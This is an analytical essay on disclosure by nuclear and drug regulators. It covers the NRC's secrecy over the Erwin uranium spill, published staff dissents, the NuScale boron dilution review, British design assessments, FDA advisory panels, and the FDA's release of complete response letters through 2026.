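Nuclear Fuel Services in Erwin, Tennessee, makes fuel for the US Navy from highly enriched uranium, which can also be used in weapons. In May 2004 the Department of Energy's naval reactors office warned the NRC in a classified letter that the public documents on this plant and a similar one in Virginia, owned by BWX Technologies, could threaten national security when combined. In August the NRC adopted a policy of marking almost everything about the two plants' naval work "Official Use Only", and it marked the policy itself the same way. It removed 1,740 documents from its public archive.

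*Update of Communication Plan for Withholding Information from the Public* (Pierson, 2005) shows how the NRC applied it. Staff checked the public website for leftover documents by searching for words such as "Navy" and the companies' names. They were to keep inspection reports, meeting notices and emails secret unless a few exceptions applied. The plan also included scripted answers for callers, including one telling anyone who already had documents about the plants that the NRC would prefer they destroy them.

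On 6 March 2006, about 35 litres of highly enriched uranium solution leaked into an enclosed work cabinet at the Erwin plant and spilled onto the floor. The liquid could have started a nuclear chain reaction if enough of it had collected in one place, such as a nearby elevator pit. A chain reaction would probably have given at least one worker a dose high enough to cause acute illness or death, according to the NRC's own account, which two members of Congress quoted in a letter (*EDO Principal Correspondence Control*, 2007). The plant closed for seven months, according to *Secrecy Shrouds Accident at Nuclear Plant* (2007), Physics Today's summary of a New York Times report.

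The NRC sent its inspection report to Tennessee's radiation office in June 2006, and its inspector at the plant talked to the mayor of Erwin, but the town's residents heard nothing from the NRC for over a year. In February 2007 the agency ordered changes to the plant's safety culture and gave anyone adversely affected 20 days to request a hearing. The order was also marked "Official Use Only", so the public could not learn that the 20 days had begun.

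The spill became public in April 2007 only because the NRC must report the most serious incidents to Congress each year. The Associated Press first reported the secrecy policy in May, according to CBS News. Congress then asked whether the agency had realised in 2004 that it was removing the public's right to take part in licensing. The NRC's chairman replied that the agency "did not explicitly address these issues" (Klein, 2007).

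The government had a real reason for secrecy, because thieves or terrorists would have wanted to know how the plant handled its uranium. The argument that harmless documents become dangerous in combination is also reasonable, and AI developers could make it about test results. But it could justify withholding any document, since any document might be the one that completes a dangerous combination. At Erwin, it was used to withhold an order that did not identify current security issues, as the NRC (2007) said when it released the order that July.

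The agency published the order with a new 20-day period for requesting a hearing, and this time it received six requests. On 31 August the commission overturned the 2004 policy. About 1,900 documents produced since January 2004 were not public, and the NRC (2007) told its staff to release those that would give people a record of its oversight, including inspection reports and enforcement actions. It expected this to take until May 2008. According to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Dingell, Stupak Applaud NRC for Eliminating Blanket Secrecy Policy* (2007), the actions covered by the old policy included 45 licence amendments.

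For later documents about the two plants, the commission told staff to redact the sensitive passages and publish the rest. Redacting takes more work than withholding the whole file, but it would have let people in Erwin learn about the spill and their right to a hearing without revealing where the plant kept its uranium.

### How the NRC publishes dissent

NRC staff have two formal ways to disagree. An employee asked to sign off on a document can refuse and write down why, which the agency calls a non-concurrence. The responsible manager has to answer in writing before the agency issues the document. An employee who thinks an established position is wrong can file a differing professional opinion. A panel of colleagues then examines it, a senior manager decides, and the employee can appeal. The employee can ask the agency to make the file public with anything sensitive removed.

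Michael Peck, a former NRC senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant on the Californian coast, used both. In 2008, the plant's owner had reported a newly discovered fault just offshore. Peck argued that this fault and two others nearby could shake the plant harder than its licence allowed for, and that the reactors should shut down until the owner showed that they complied with the licence. The NRC held that the reactors were safe because engineers had already analysed the plant for a stronger earthquake on a larger fault.

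Peck filed a non-concurrence in 2012 and a differing professional opinion in 2013. An NRC panel rejected his case, and the agency's executive director rejected his appeal in September 2014. The NRC then released the file, which showed that the dispute was largely about which earthquake the licence required the plant to withstand. Readers could compare Peck's argument with the panel's reply, whereas an ordinary inspection report would have given only the agency's conclusion.

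The weakness was that the public found out late. The reactors had kept running for more than a year while the NRC considered Peck's opinion, and the public learned of it in August 2014 because the Associated Press had obtained a copy. The NRC did better with NuScale's first design, when it published its staff's dissents with the safety evaluation. Publication at the NRC also depends partly on the dissenter, who may not want the attention, whereas the FDA has to publish its reviewers' disagreements.

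### What Britain publishes while it assesses a design

In Britain a company can ask regulators to assess a reactor design before anyone has chosen a site for it. This generic design assessment is voluntary, but regulators expect a company that enters it to publish its safety case online and invite comments. Rolls-Royce SMR has published successive versions of the safety case for its 470-megawatt pressurised water reactor, leaving out material that it considers commercially confidential or that could compromise security.

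The assessment has three steps. In the first, the company and the regulators agree on what the assessment will cover. In the second, the regulators look for fundamental problems, and in the third they examine the detailed evidence. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) publishes a summary at the end of the second step, along with separate reports by its specialists, such as the one on fuel and core. The Rolls-Royce design completed the second step in July 2024, and ONR had found no fundamental shortfall that would prevent it from being built in Britain. If ONR is satisfied after the third step, it issues a design acceptance confirmation, but the company still needs a licence for each site.

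The company itself answers the comments, so they reach the people who know the design best. But those people also have an interest in playing down problems, and the process therefore depends on regulators reading the replies critically.

ONR also publishes some of its doubts before it has resolved them. When its specialists find a significant gap in the company's case, they issue a "regulatory observation", which explains what is missing and what they expect the company to do. The company answers with a plan, and ONR puts both documents online. EMA, by contrast, doesn't publish its list of questions while it is still assessing a medicine.

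A provisional doubt could frighten people who might live near a reactor, just as it could frighten patients. The British practice suggests that a regulator can manage this by publishing the doubt together with the plan for resolving it. This is easier with reactors than with medicines, because the public has no immediate decision to make about a reactor, while a patient may stop taking a similar medicine because of a headline.

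The US NRC's evaluation of NuScale lets an engineer follow one technical argument through to the regulator's conclusion and see where text is missing. The British documents are better for following a disagreement while there is still time to add evidence.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The NRC now works faster. The NRC (2025) announced on 1 December 2025 that its staff had finished the safety evaluation of TerraPower's Kemmerer plant a month ahead of an already shortened schedule. The NRC (2026) reports that the commission authorised the construction permit on 4 March 2026, its first for a commercial reactor in nearly a decade. Outsiders therefore had about three months to read the evaluation and object before the decision.

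A more serious change happened outside the NRC. The Department of Energy is running a programme to get new experimental reactors built quickly, which aimed to have at least three built by 4 July 2026. It authorises them under its own safety orders instead of an NRC licence, and those orders cover almost everything about a reactor's operation, including its safety systems and security. According to *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* (2026), a report by the American public radio network NPR that OPB carried in January 2026, the department rewrote the orders over the previous autumn and winter and gave the new versions to the companies it was regulating but not to the public.

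The department replied that it had shared early copies with the companies as part of an "iterative effort" to develop the rules. But the copies NPR saw had "Approved" on their covers and were not marked as drafts (Michigan Public, 2026). NPR found that the new orders were 750 pages shorter than the old ones, a cut of about two-thirds, and that they loosened protections for groundwater, among other things.

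NPR's *Secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules are made public* reported in February that the rules had appeared on the website of Idaho National Laboratory, which runs the programme. The laboratory told NPR this in response to a freedom of information request. Ten companies had received the rules earlier and some were already building, so critics could no longer influence the rules before the companies began to rely on them.

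The department's shorter rules aren't necessarily weaker, since it may have removed some requirements that did little for safety. Lyman (2026), in *Breaking News Discovery of Rewritten Nuclear Safety, Security Directives*, objected mainly to the standards that replaced the old ones, which he described as vague, hard to enforce and leaving a lot to the companies' discretion. If he is right, outsiders could read the full published safety file for one of these reactors and still be unable to show that the company's evidence fell short, because the rule wouldn't specify how much evidence was enough.

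## Does disclosure before the decision improve it?

Disclosure before the decision can improve it, provided objections arrive while the company can still change the product or the regulator can still change its mind. In the United States, the FDA and the NRC both ask panels of outside experts to review some applications, mostly in public, before deciding on them. Neither agency has to take the advice. NuScale redesigned part of its reactor after one of these panels pressed the company on a hazard it had not properly analysed. The FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab even though its panel had found the evidence inadequate.

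### How an FDA panel works

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires agencies to announce advisory panel meetings in advance, hold them in public and let outsiders comment. An agency can close part of a meeting to protect trade secrets and remove them from the published papers. The act covers the FDA's panels and the NRC's reactor committee.

The FDA division reviewing a product usually decides whether to convene an advisory committee, according to Relias Media's *More Transparency Might Bolster Trust in FDA Advisory Committees*. For a new drug, the agency must consult a committee before approving it or explain in writing why it didn't, as the newsletter *Worst Pills, Best Pills* points out.

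The company and the FDA's reviewers each write a briefing document. The FDA removes confidential commercial information from both before posting them, and encourages companies to write theirs without any. Companies have good reason to cooperate, because they can hardly argue their case in public using data that must stay confidential.

The papers usually appear about two business days before the meeting. *FDA staff scrutinizes evidence supporting Moderna’s flu vaccine* (Alvarado, 2026) reported the staff's criticisms on a Tuesday, and the panel met that Thursday. A journalist can find the main criticisms in two days, but a statistician would struggle to check an analysis in that time. Members of the public who want to speak at the meeting usually have to register before the papers are out, so they may not know what the FDA's reviewers are worried about.

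At the meeting, the company and the FDA present their cases and answer questions. The public hearing lasts at least an hour. The members then discuss questions the FDA has drafted and usually vote on some of them, all at the same time so that they don't influence each other. Afterwards they explain their votes, which may be the most useful part. Pink Sheet observed in *US FDA, Advisory Committees Rarely Disagree* that the agency pays more attention to the reasons for the votes than to the totals.

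### How often does the FDA follow the vote?

The FDA usually follows its advisory committees' votes, but the agreement rate depends on what researchers count. Audrey Zhang, then a medical student at New York University, and colleagues examined 376 panel votes from 2008 to 2015 and found 78% agreement. Zhang told BioWorld that people often quoted a rate above 90%. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (2023), by C. Joseph Ross Daval of Harvard Medical School and colleagues, covers 409 meetings on human drugs. Wonder's *Association of Advisory Committee votes with US FDA* (2023) reports that the FDA's actions matched 88% of the votes. The consultancy 3D Communications looked at drugs and devices from 2017 to 2022 and found only six approvals against a negative vote, according to Pink Sheet's *Advisory Committee Disagreement With US FDA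 On Approval Decisions*.

Researchers often have to infer whether a panel favored approving a drug. McKinsey's *FDA advisory committee outcomes* covers 543 drug meetings from 2001 to 2010. Of these, 281 concerned particular applications, and only 85 of those included a vote on whether to approve. A panel might instead vote on whether a trial showed a benefit, and researchers then have to decide whether a "yes" means the panel supported approval.

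A high rate of agreement also doesn't prove that panels influence the FDA. The agency writes the questions and presents its own analysis before the vote, so the members may be agreeing with the reviewers. The FDA also chooses which drugs to refer. Craven (2022) reported in *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval decreased* that the share of newly approved drugs that had gone to a panel fell from 59% in 2011 to 6% in 2021, so for most drugs approved in 2021 there was no vote to follow.

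### The panel on aducanumab

The panel met on 6 November 2020. Biogen and the FDA had taken the unusual step of combining their views in one briefing document, in which the FDA's clinical reviewers assessed the drug favourably. The papers also included the critical analysis by Massie, the FDA's statistician. When the FDA asked whether the one successful trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked, ten members voted no and one was uncertain.

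Disclosure had worked well up to this point. The panel had two opposing analyses of the same trials and rejected the one that the FDA's clinical staff preferred. But the FDA then based its approval on plaque removal, which the panel had never voted on. Three members resigned in protest. One of them, Aaron Kesselheim, has worked with Daval on studies of panel votes, which is relevant to reading his criticism of the FDA.

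The FDA was free to change its reasoning, and new analysis can justify a change. But it could have published the new argument and returned to the panel with it before deciding. Without that step, an agency can publish all the evidence for one argument and then rely on another that no outsider has had a chance to test.

### How the reactor committee works

The Atomic Energy Act gives the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards a permanent role advising the NRC on "the hazards of proposed or existing reactor facilities" and on proposed safety standards, according to the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* page. Its members may follow a design for years and pick the issues that concern them, whereas an FDA panel often meets for a single day to answer the agency's questions.

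The committee publishes transcripts and slides from its meetings, but closes sessions when it needs to discuss proprietary details. It gives its advice in public letters. The NRC's staff normally answer these in public, although the committee sometimes tells them it doesn't need a reply.

Outsiders can present technical evidence directly to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. A chemical reaction is affecting the concrete at the Seabrook nuclear plant in New Hampshire, and in spring 2025 a subcommittee visited the plant and held a meeting nearby. C-10, a group that includes local residents, sent questions, and its consultant Victor Saouma gave a presentation. According to the committee's *Summary Report* (2025), the members mostly discussed whether test results from a federal laboratory applied to Seabrook, and decided that they needed to hear from the NRC staff who had evaluated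 those tests. The residents' expert got a much better hearing than he would have in a few minutes of public comment.

### Boron in the NuScale reactor

At the end of 2016, NuScale applied for approval of its first design, a plant with up to 12 small reactors. One of the issues the committee chose to examine closely was what would happen to boron in the cooling water during an accident.

Boron absorbs neutrons and helps keep the reactor shut down. NuScale's emergency cooling uses no pumps. Water boils in the core, and the steam condenses on cooler surfaces and flows back. Most of the boron stays in the core, so the condensed water contains almost none. This water collects in the downcomer, a space through which water returns to the bottom of the core. If a lot of it entered the core quickly, the chain reaction could restart and damage the fuel.

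After the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards raised the problem of boron dilution in February 2020, NuScale recorded in an internal report that it had missed the problem. It proposed adding holes to help the water mix and changing the settings for the emergency valves. The committee wrote in its letter of 1 June, *NuScale Areas of Focus* (2020), that it still could not reach a final conclusion on the design's safety until the issue was resolved. NuScale had put the chance of core damage at about 3 in 10 billion per reactor per year. The committee replied that nobody could substantiate such a large safety margin while the calculation left out boron dilution.

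In the NRC's *NuScale Area of Focus* (2020), the staff answered each of the letter's six points. They promised to keep evaluating the risk calculations, but responded to the committee's refusal to reach a conclusion only by acknowledging its viewpoint.

The committee's questions had more effect on one of the NRC's engineers. At a meeting on 3 June, members asked what would happen if operators added water to the reactor after the emergency valves had opened. Lu (2020) followed this up in *Evaluation of NuScale Post ECCS Actuation Boron Dilution Events* and concluded that the extra water could push diluted water into the core. Lu roughly estimated the chance of core damage at between 1 in 3 million and 1 in 30,000, at least a thousand times NuScale's figure. Even the higher number was below the NRC's benchmark of 1 in 10,000 per year, but Lu refused to endorse the relevant parts of the safety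 evaluation.

Lu's supervisor disagreed with most of this in a published reply. Adding water at the wrong time would take several deliberate steps, so the NRC treated it as an operator error and considered it in the study of accident probabilities instead of the standard accident analysis. The agency's researchers had found that one such sequence might cause a dangerous power surge, but only in highly unlikely circumstances.

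An outside engineer can follow most of this dispute in the public versions. But empty brackets replace Lu's explanation of why NuScale missed the problem. That explanation would help others judge whether the company was likely to have missed anything else. The redaction was also inconsistent, because in one place the supervisor's reply hides an assumption about how well the water mixes, and in another it appears to state it.

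On 29 July the committee recommended approval. By then NuScale had amended its application again, and the remaining danger came mainly from what operators might do while recovering from an accident. In its *Report on the Safety Aspects of the NuScale Small Modular Reactor* (2020), the committee still called boron dilution the most important omission from the company's risk study, and it asked to review a recovery plan when someone applied to build the plant. It also recorded that its members disagreed on two other issues, including whether NuScale should have finished its work on the steam generators before approval.

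In November, after the recommendation, the committee rejected three of the staff's answers on boron and put off the issue until a licence application. In *Boron Dilution Events in the NuScale Power Module*, committee member March-Leuba (2020) complained that the staff had relied on two research papers without covering them in detail in their safety evaluation or presentations. March-Leuba accepted the delay but wanted a thorough review before anybody received a licence.

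The NRC certified the design in January 2023, before that review had taken place. NuScale addressed the problem in its later US460 design, which has mixing holes at several heights and baskets of boron that dissolve into the water during an accident. The company had changed its position considerably since 2020, when it told the NRC that a system for adding boron, of the kind Lu had suggested, "does not make the design safer" (NuScale, 2020). In May 2025 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards concluded that NuScale had resolved the committee's concerns.

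The reviewers probably deserve much of the credit, since the committee's report links the new features to concerns from the earlier review. But NuScale had to revise the design anyway because it was raising each reactor's power by more than half. The committee could press the company on boron because its members could read confidential documents and question the engineers. Publication mainly made the issue harder to drop. Greentech Media, for example, drew on the committee's criticism in *NuScale Faces Questions on Nuclear Reactor Safety and Financing Its First Project* and asked NuScale and its first customer to respond.

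### The case against open review

Panels take time to organise. Paul Romness, who runs the drug company OS Therapies, told BioSpace that the FDA's own teams often reach a decision long before the agency could arrange a public meeting. But a panel can save time by concentrating on what is new. For the US460, the reactor committee held 70% fewer meetings than for NuScale's first design and wrote one letter instead of 28. The NRC approved the design two months ahead of schedule, according to its *NuScale US460* page. Reviewers had already done much of the work during the earlier review, so a completely new design would probably take longer.

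Conflicts of interest are harder to avoid, because the people who know most about a treatment have often worked with the companies developing it. In April 2025 the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, moved to limit drug company employees' participation in panels. Kristina Capiak, a consultant at Arthur D. Little, told BioSpace that the stricter approach may have deprived the agency of specialist knowledge when it was already short of staff. I think the FDA is right to keep drug company employees from acting as independent judges. The case for excluding experts with weaker ties is less clear, and the audience at an open meeting can at least compare their declared interests with their arguments.

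Critics can also dismiss the meetings as theatre, which is partly fair for the public hearing. HealthDay's *Most speakers at FDA advisory committee meetings support drug approval* describes a study of 161 meetings from 2015 to 2023, with 1,481 public testimonies. Nearly half of the speakers were patients or their relatives, and only 13% were public health advocates from groups not tied to a disease. Patients can explain which risks they would accept, but a panel that hears mostly from supporters of a drug will learn little about the flaws in its trials. The criticism applies less to the votes, since the aducanumab panel rejected the view of the FDA's clinical reviewers.

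Disclosure can also move share prices. Biogen's shares rose by more than 40% on the day the aducanumab papers appeared, then fell by more than a quarter on the first trading day after the panel's vote. Such swings reward whoever reads fastest and may put pressure on reviewers. But the FDA releases the papers to everyone at once. If it kept them secret, investors would depend more on the company's own account of its evidence, and the final decision would probably move the price more.

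### Nine months without a drug panel

In July 2025 an FDA panel voted 10–1 that Otsuka and Lundbeck had not established that their drug Rexulti worked for post-traumatic stress disorder. The agency rejected the application in September. Its next panels on drug applications were two sessions on AstraZeneca cancer drugs, scheduled for 30 April 2026.

Observers in BioSpace's *FDA’s end to 9-month adcomm drought a ‘narrow restart’* (2026) blamed the nine-month gap in advisory committee meetings partly on unstable leadership, since the FDA's drug centre was on its fifth head in 16 months. They also mentioned stricter handling of conflicts of interest and agency leaders' scepticism about panels. McCaughan (2026), in *US FDA’s Push For Greater Transparency*, noted that panels had let the FDA be more open about its concerns while still reviewing a product. Without a meeting, the public may not hear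 of those concerns until after the decision.

A consultant interviewed by BioSpace warned that a single day of meetings was not a lasting change. More panels followed that summer. In June, a panel unanimously backed Moderna's flu vaccine, which the FDA had refused to review earlier in the year (Alvarado, 2026, *Moderna flu vaccine wins unanimous support from FDA panel*). On 29 July, a panel decided that Capricor had not proved the benefits of its cell therapy for heart disease in patients with Duchenne muscular dystrophy (Fidler, 2026, *Capricor Duchenne cell therapy voted down by FDA panel*). The next day, another panel supported Replimune's melanoma drug, which the FDA had rejected twice and the agency's scientists still doubted (Gardner, 2026, *Replimune melanoma drug wins support of FDA panel*).

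A public meeting lets outsiders see when the evidence is thin, but it can't make the panel demand more, as the meeting on peptides that July showed. The panel considered whether pharmacies should be able to make medicines from these substances more widely. It narrowly supported four of them despite a lack of substantive evidence that they were safe or worked, according to Fidler (2026), in *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*. For two of the four, the vote was 8–6 with one abstention (RAPS's *FDA advisory committee backs two controversial peptides* (2026)).

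### Cutting back the reactor committee

On 23 May 2025, two days after the committee reported on the US460, President Trump ordered the NRC to cut the committee's staff and functions to the minimum the law requires. He also directed the committee to focus its licensing reviews on truly novel or noteworthy issues (Federal Register, 2025). Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists objected that the committee had recently added members and expertise to deal with new reactor designs, and would now have to lose members (Government Executive, 2025).

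The committee still exists, and in January 2026 it elected new leaders and announced a new member. The NRC interprets the committee's minimum duties as reviewing new reactors and proposed safety standards, and the commission can give it more work. After the order, the committee reported on TerraPower's Kemmerer plant and two older plants, Palisades and Seabrook. But it now produces far fewer reports. It produced 31 between December 2018 and December 2019, while the NRC lists five from the date of the order to mid-November 2025. Some of the decline began before the order, as the single letter on the US460 shows, and the number of reports also depends on how many applications arrive.

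The narrower role should still cover a problem like NuScale's boron dilution, because it concerned a new design. The committee is less likely to review problems at older plants. In March 2026 the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* page listed a rule called "Rescission of Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Functions", planned for 30 June. The agency intended to issue it as a direct final rule, without the usual public comment on a proposal. If the committee keeps only its minimum duties, the commission may have to give permission before the committee can consider evidence from residents worried about the concrete at a plant like Seabrook.

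## Should refusals and withdrawn applications be published?

Regulators should publish refusals and withdrawals, because a record that contains only approvals misleads anyone trying to work out the standard for approval. Suppose the FDA approves two drugs for a muscle disease because they improved a blood marker, and refuses three others that improved the same marker. A doctor or rival company that sees only the approvals will conclude that improving the marker is enough for approval. The refusals would show that it usually isn't, and might explain how the two approved drugs differed.

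Refusals also tend to involve the hardest questions. Kroetsch (2026), in *Who Owns the FDA's Thinking?*, points out that the FDA approves the vast majority of novel drugs it reviews, because companies rarely apply when they expect to fail. A refusal therefore usually means that a company misjudged what the agency wanted, often on a question the agency had not considered before.

### What Europe and Canada publish

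EMA publishes information about most refused and withdrawn applications. It usually releases an EPAR on a refused medicine, the assessment of a withdrawn application as it stood, or a question-and-answer document, depending on the circumstances (Craven, 2026, *Experts propose suggestions to improve transparency of FDA complete response letters*).

Companies see the assessors' criticisms months before the public does, so they can still avoid some disclosure by withdrawing before the committee adopts its report.

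A regulator can announce that an application failed without explaining why, as Health Canada has done. *New drug submissions in Canada* counted 272 new active substances that Health Canada considered between December 2015 and the end of 2022, of which it approved 257. In 11 cases the company withdrew after the regulator had found deficiencies in the data that would have prevented approval. Health Canada generally gave few or no details of those deficiencies, so a researcher could learn that a drug had failed but not whether it was dangerous, ineffective or just badly tested.

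### What American companies left out

When the FDA decides not to approve a drug application in its present form, it sends the company a complete response letter, which lists the deficiencies and may recommend ways to fix them. For decades the agency kept these letters secret unless it later approved the drug. Under its regulation 21 CFR 314.430, as quoted in Arnold & Porter's *Transparency So Radical It Overlooks Law and Tradition* (2025), the FDA also "will not publicly disclose the existence of an application" before sending an approval letter.

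The secrecy therefore applied to the same drugs that were missing from the public record, so outsiders had to rely on what the company chose to announce about them.

In an analysis published in 2015, FDA researchers tested how reliable these announcements were by comparing the reasons in 61 complete response letters with those in the companies' press releases. According to Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response*, the companies disclosed 93 of the agency's 687 reasons, or about 14%. The FDA adds that companies left out 85% of its concerns about safety and efficacy. When the agency had called for a new clinical trial for safety or efficacy, companies failed to disclose this about 40% of the time.

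The 14% figure probably makes companies look somewhat worse than they were, because it gives a minor point as much weight as one that blocks approval, and nobody expects a press release to cover every detail. Leaving out the need for a new trial is much harder to excuse, because a new trial can delay a drug for years, and both investors and patients waiting for the drug would want to know.

Companies disclosed even less when the FDA refused to review an application at all, as it initially did with Moderna's flu vaccine. *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) examined 103 such letters. Companies had announced only 16 of them and disclosed 35 of the 644 reasons, most of which concerned science rather than paperwork. The FDA's recent promises of openness cover only complete response letters, so they don't address this larger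 gap in disclosure.

The agency's own transparency task force had proposed publishing the letters in 2010, but companies objected and the FDA did not act. Scott Gottlieb, a later commissioner, spoke in favour of publication at his confirmation hearing and then decided against it. Life Science Leader quotes him as saying that the obstacle was the staff time needed to redact the letters, "never industry objections".

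### From July 2025 to December 2026

On 10 July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 letters from 2020 to 2024, all for drugs it had since approved, and called this "radical transparency". Wicks and Butler (2025), in *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy?*, noted that the vast majority were already public in the approval packages. Putting them in one searchable database was useful, but the release included no letters for drugs that the FDA had not approved.

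On 4 September, the FDA released 89 letters on pending or withdrawn applications and promised to publish new ones promptly. It would remove trade secrets, confidential commercial information and personal data, but keep the companies' names. Wicks and Butler (2025) observed in *Radical Transparency, Act II* that the public had never had access to such letters before.

By April 2026 the database held over 300 letters, according to BioSpace. On 20 April the law firm Covington & Burling, on behalf of an unnamed drug company, filed a citizen petition asking the FDA to change the policy. Almost anyone can send the agency this kind of formal request. The FDA then stopped posting letters without announcing it. A government spokesperson told Fierce Biotech only in July that the agency had "temporarily paused" the releases in April.

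Days later, on 10 July, the FDA posted a new batch of letters. Fierce Biotech counted 14, while BioCentury's *FDA resumes CRL releases, citing ‘commitment to transparency’* (2026) reported 16. One concerned a cancer treatment from Hengrui and Elevar, and Hengrui had announced the refusal the same day. The government told Fierce Biotech that the FDA had spent the pause strengthening its process for reviewing and redacting the letters.

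The agency also planned to support the policy with a formal rule. Eglovitch (2026) reported in *FDA plans rules to rein in drug ads* that the agency intended to propose a rule in October 2026 ending the presumption that the existence of an application is confidential. Agencies often miss such dates, sometimes by years. On 2 October the FDA put complete response letters first in its new plan for greater transparency. On 12 November, Liu reported that the agency appeared to have paused the releases again.

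If there was a second pause, it was short. The FDA rejected Summit Therapeutics' lung cancer drug ivonescimab on 13 November and Capricor's cell therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy a week later. Both rejection letters were on its website by 2 December, when Hobbs (2026) in *Watchdog Wednesday* called the posting rapid.

As of December 2026, the FDA is publishing at least its most prominent rejections, but outsiders can't count on this continuing. Marty Makary, the commissioner who started the policy, left in May, and RAPS's *This Week at FDA* reports that the agency is now changing its acting commissioner again. Even if the FDA proposed its rule on time, the rule would normally need public comment before taking effect. Until then, the agency could suspend the releases again, much as EMA suspended Policy 0070.

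### What the petition asks for

The petition's main request is modest. Before releasing a letter, the FDA would tell the company and give it ten days to object. If the agency released the letter over an objection, it would have to give the company its reasons in writing. *CRL Release Update* (Dickos and Butler, 2026) explains that the FDA already does much the same when somebody requests a company's records under the Freedom of Information Act. That process also gives the company a few days to ask a court to block the release.

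The petition ends, however, by arguing that the releases are unlawful and that the FDA should stop them immediately. The law firm examined 127 letters on unapproved applications and found that at least 36 concerned applications nobody had publicly disclosed. It also complained that the FDA had left substantive information about the deficiencies in almost half of the letters, and that four letters revealed clinical details of great value to competitors.

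One of the petition's examples is the letter to Stealth BioTherapeutics about elamipretide, a drug for Barth syndrome, a very rare genetic disorder. The FDA had discussed the p-values in the company's placebo-controlled trial. It had also questioned a second study that compared treated patients with people outside the trial, because the two groups might have differed from the start.

Good Science Project's *FDA and Improved Transparency* looked up the passages and found p-values of 0.97 and 0.89, which give essentially no sign that a drug works. The FDA had also posted more than 200 pages on elamipretide before an advisory committee meeting. It granted the drug accelerated approval soon after rejecting it, so it would have released the letter anyway under its old practice. If this is one of the worst redaction failures the petitioner could find, the FDA did fairly well.

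Arnold & Porter, a law firm critical of the policy, found that the FDA had redacted the September 2025 letters inconsistently. Nearly all of them cited manufacturing or compliance problems, but the agency removed many of the specifics. This can be unfair to a company, because readers who know only that inspectors found something wrong at its factory may assume the problem is worse than it is. Adding a sentence on how serious the problem was would be fairer and more informative.

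### Is the FDA allowed to do this?

The petition has a good legal argument on one point. In its regulation, the FDA promises not to reveal that an unapproved application exists, and publishing a rejection letter reveals it. In *Complete Response Letters*, the introduction to its database, the agency bases its authority to publish on the Freedom of Information Act, the law on approval packages and its disclosure regulations, including the one that contains the promise. The law on approval packages gives little support for publishing letters about unapproved drugs. The FDA is also planning to change the regulation and, according to Craven, has asked for explicit statutory authority, which suggests that it sees the weakness too.

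A new rule could fix that problem, but it wouldn't settle how much of each letter is confidential, which depends partly on whether its release would harm the company commercially. The FDA defends publication by arguing that the letters help other companies avoid mistakes. According to the petition, this is exactly the harm the law is meant to prevent, since a competitor could use the letters as a "roadmap". By this reasoning, the case for withholding a letter gets stronger as the letter becomes more useful to other companies.

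Kroetsch answers that the useful part of a letter is the FDA's thinking, not the company's secrets. But he concedes that the two are hard to separate, because the agency mostly develops its standards one application at a time. Its view of a trial design makes little sense without some description of the trial. Still, a reader can learn that the FDA rejected a comparison group, and why, without learning how the company makes its drug. EMA draws a similar distinction between general description and detail in its assessment reports.

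### Will the letters become less frank?

Lawyers for drug companies also worry that publication might hinder discussion between companies and regulators. RAPS's *Expert* raised this concern in the headline of its June 2026 report on a talk by Eva Temkin of Arnold & Porter. If reviewers know that journalists will read a letter within weeks, they might write it more cautiously, and the company would get less useful advice.

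This fear is plausible, but publication isn't new to the FDA's reviewers. Any rejection letter they wrote could become public, and normally did if the drug was later approved. One of the petition's own complaints is that the letters are detailed enough to guide competitors. The timing has changed, since a letter may now appear while the company is still deciding whether to reapply.

The greater risk may be that companies stop volunteering their doubts to regulators, as PTC warned in the dispute over Translarna. Arnold & Porter advises drug companies to pay careful attention to what they discuss with the FDA and submit to it, because a later letter may reflect it. Some of this care is harmless, such as marking confidential passages clearly.

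### Who gains from publication?

Investors benefit first, because they can act on a letter the day it appears. Ritu Baral, an analyst at the investment bank TD Cowen, told BioSpace that investors' reaction had been "unanimously positive". Debevoise's *FDA's Real-Time Release of Complete Response Letters ("CRLs")* (2026) warns that shareholders and enforcement agencies may compare companies' statements with the letters, and that discrepancies could end up in court.

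This seems to be having an effect. Analysts in BioSpace's *FDA’s CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability* thought companies had become more forthcoming about rejections since July 2025. That is only an impression, but researchers could now test it by repeating the 2015 comparison with newer letters.

Capricor's second rejection shows why companies' accounts still need checking. The company announced that the FDA had found "clinical deficiencies" and insufficient evidence that its therapy worked. *FDA again turns back Capricor Duchenne cell therapy* (Wu, 2026) reports that the FDA took the unusual step of issuing its own statement, which accused Capricor of "serious data integrity violations" in the main study, including breaches of blinding and changes to the statistical plan after the fact. These are the agency's allegations, but they give patients' families a very different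 reason to doubt the results than "clinical deficiencies" does.

Capricor made a fair complaint about how the FDA published its first rejection letter, from July 2025. According to TipRanks, the company said that the FDA had posted the letter without warning and had not released Capricor's written reply, which answered some of the criticisms and proposed a way forward. A rejection letter gives only the FDA's side of a scientific dispute, so if the company has replied, the FDA should publish the reply beside the letter, with the same redactions.

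Patients also benefit, but less directly. Most can't take a drug that the FDA has refused, so the letter won't immediately change what they do. The letter matters more to someone deciding whether to join another trial of the same drug. It matters most when doctors already prescribe the drug for something else, as they did with Rexulti when the FDA refused it for post-traumatic stress disorder, because they can still prescribe it for the refused use. However, few patients could follow a redacted technical letter, and the FDA publishes no equivalent of the EMA's question-and-answer documents.

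The letters could help later developers avoid failed trials. Kroetsch argues that publishing them is also a duty to trial volunteers, who shouldn't have to take part in an experiment whose design the FDA has already found inadequate in someone else's application. He adds that large companies have built up private collections of correspondence with the agency, which give them an advantage over newcomers that has little to do with the quality of their drugs.

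The petitioner's concern about free-riding is most convincing for the first drug of a new kind. A reader commenting on the Good Science Project's post gave the example of FDA advice on which biological marker to measure when published research has not settled the question. A company may have worked for years to reach the stage where it receives that advice, and if it were published, a competitor could simply read it. The company would still have its patents, data and head start, so publication probably wouldn't discourage much research. But as Kroetsch admits, there is little evidence either way.

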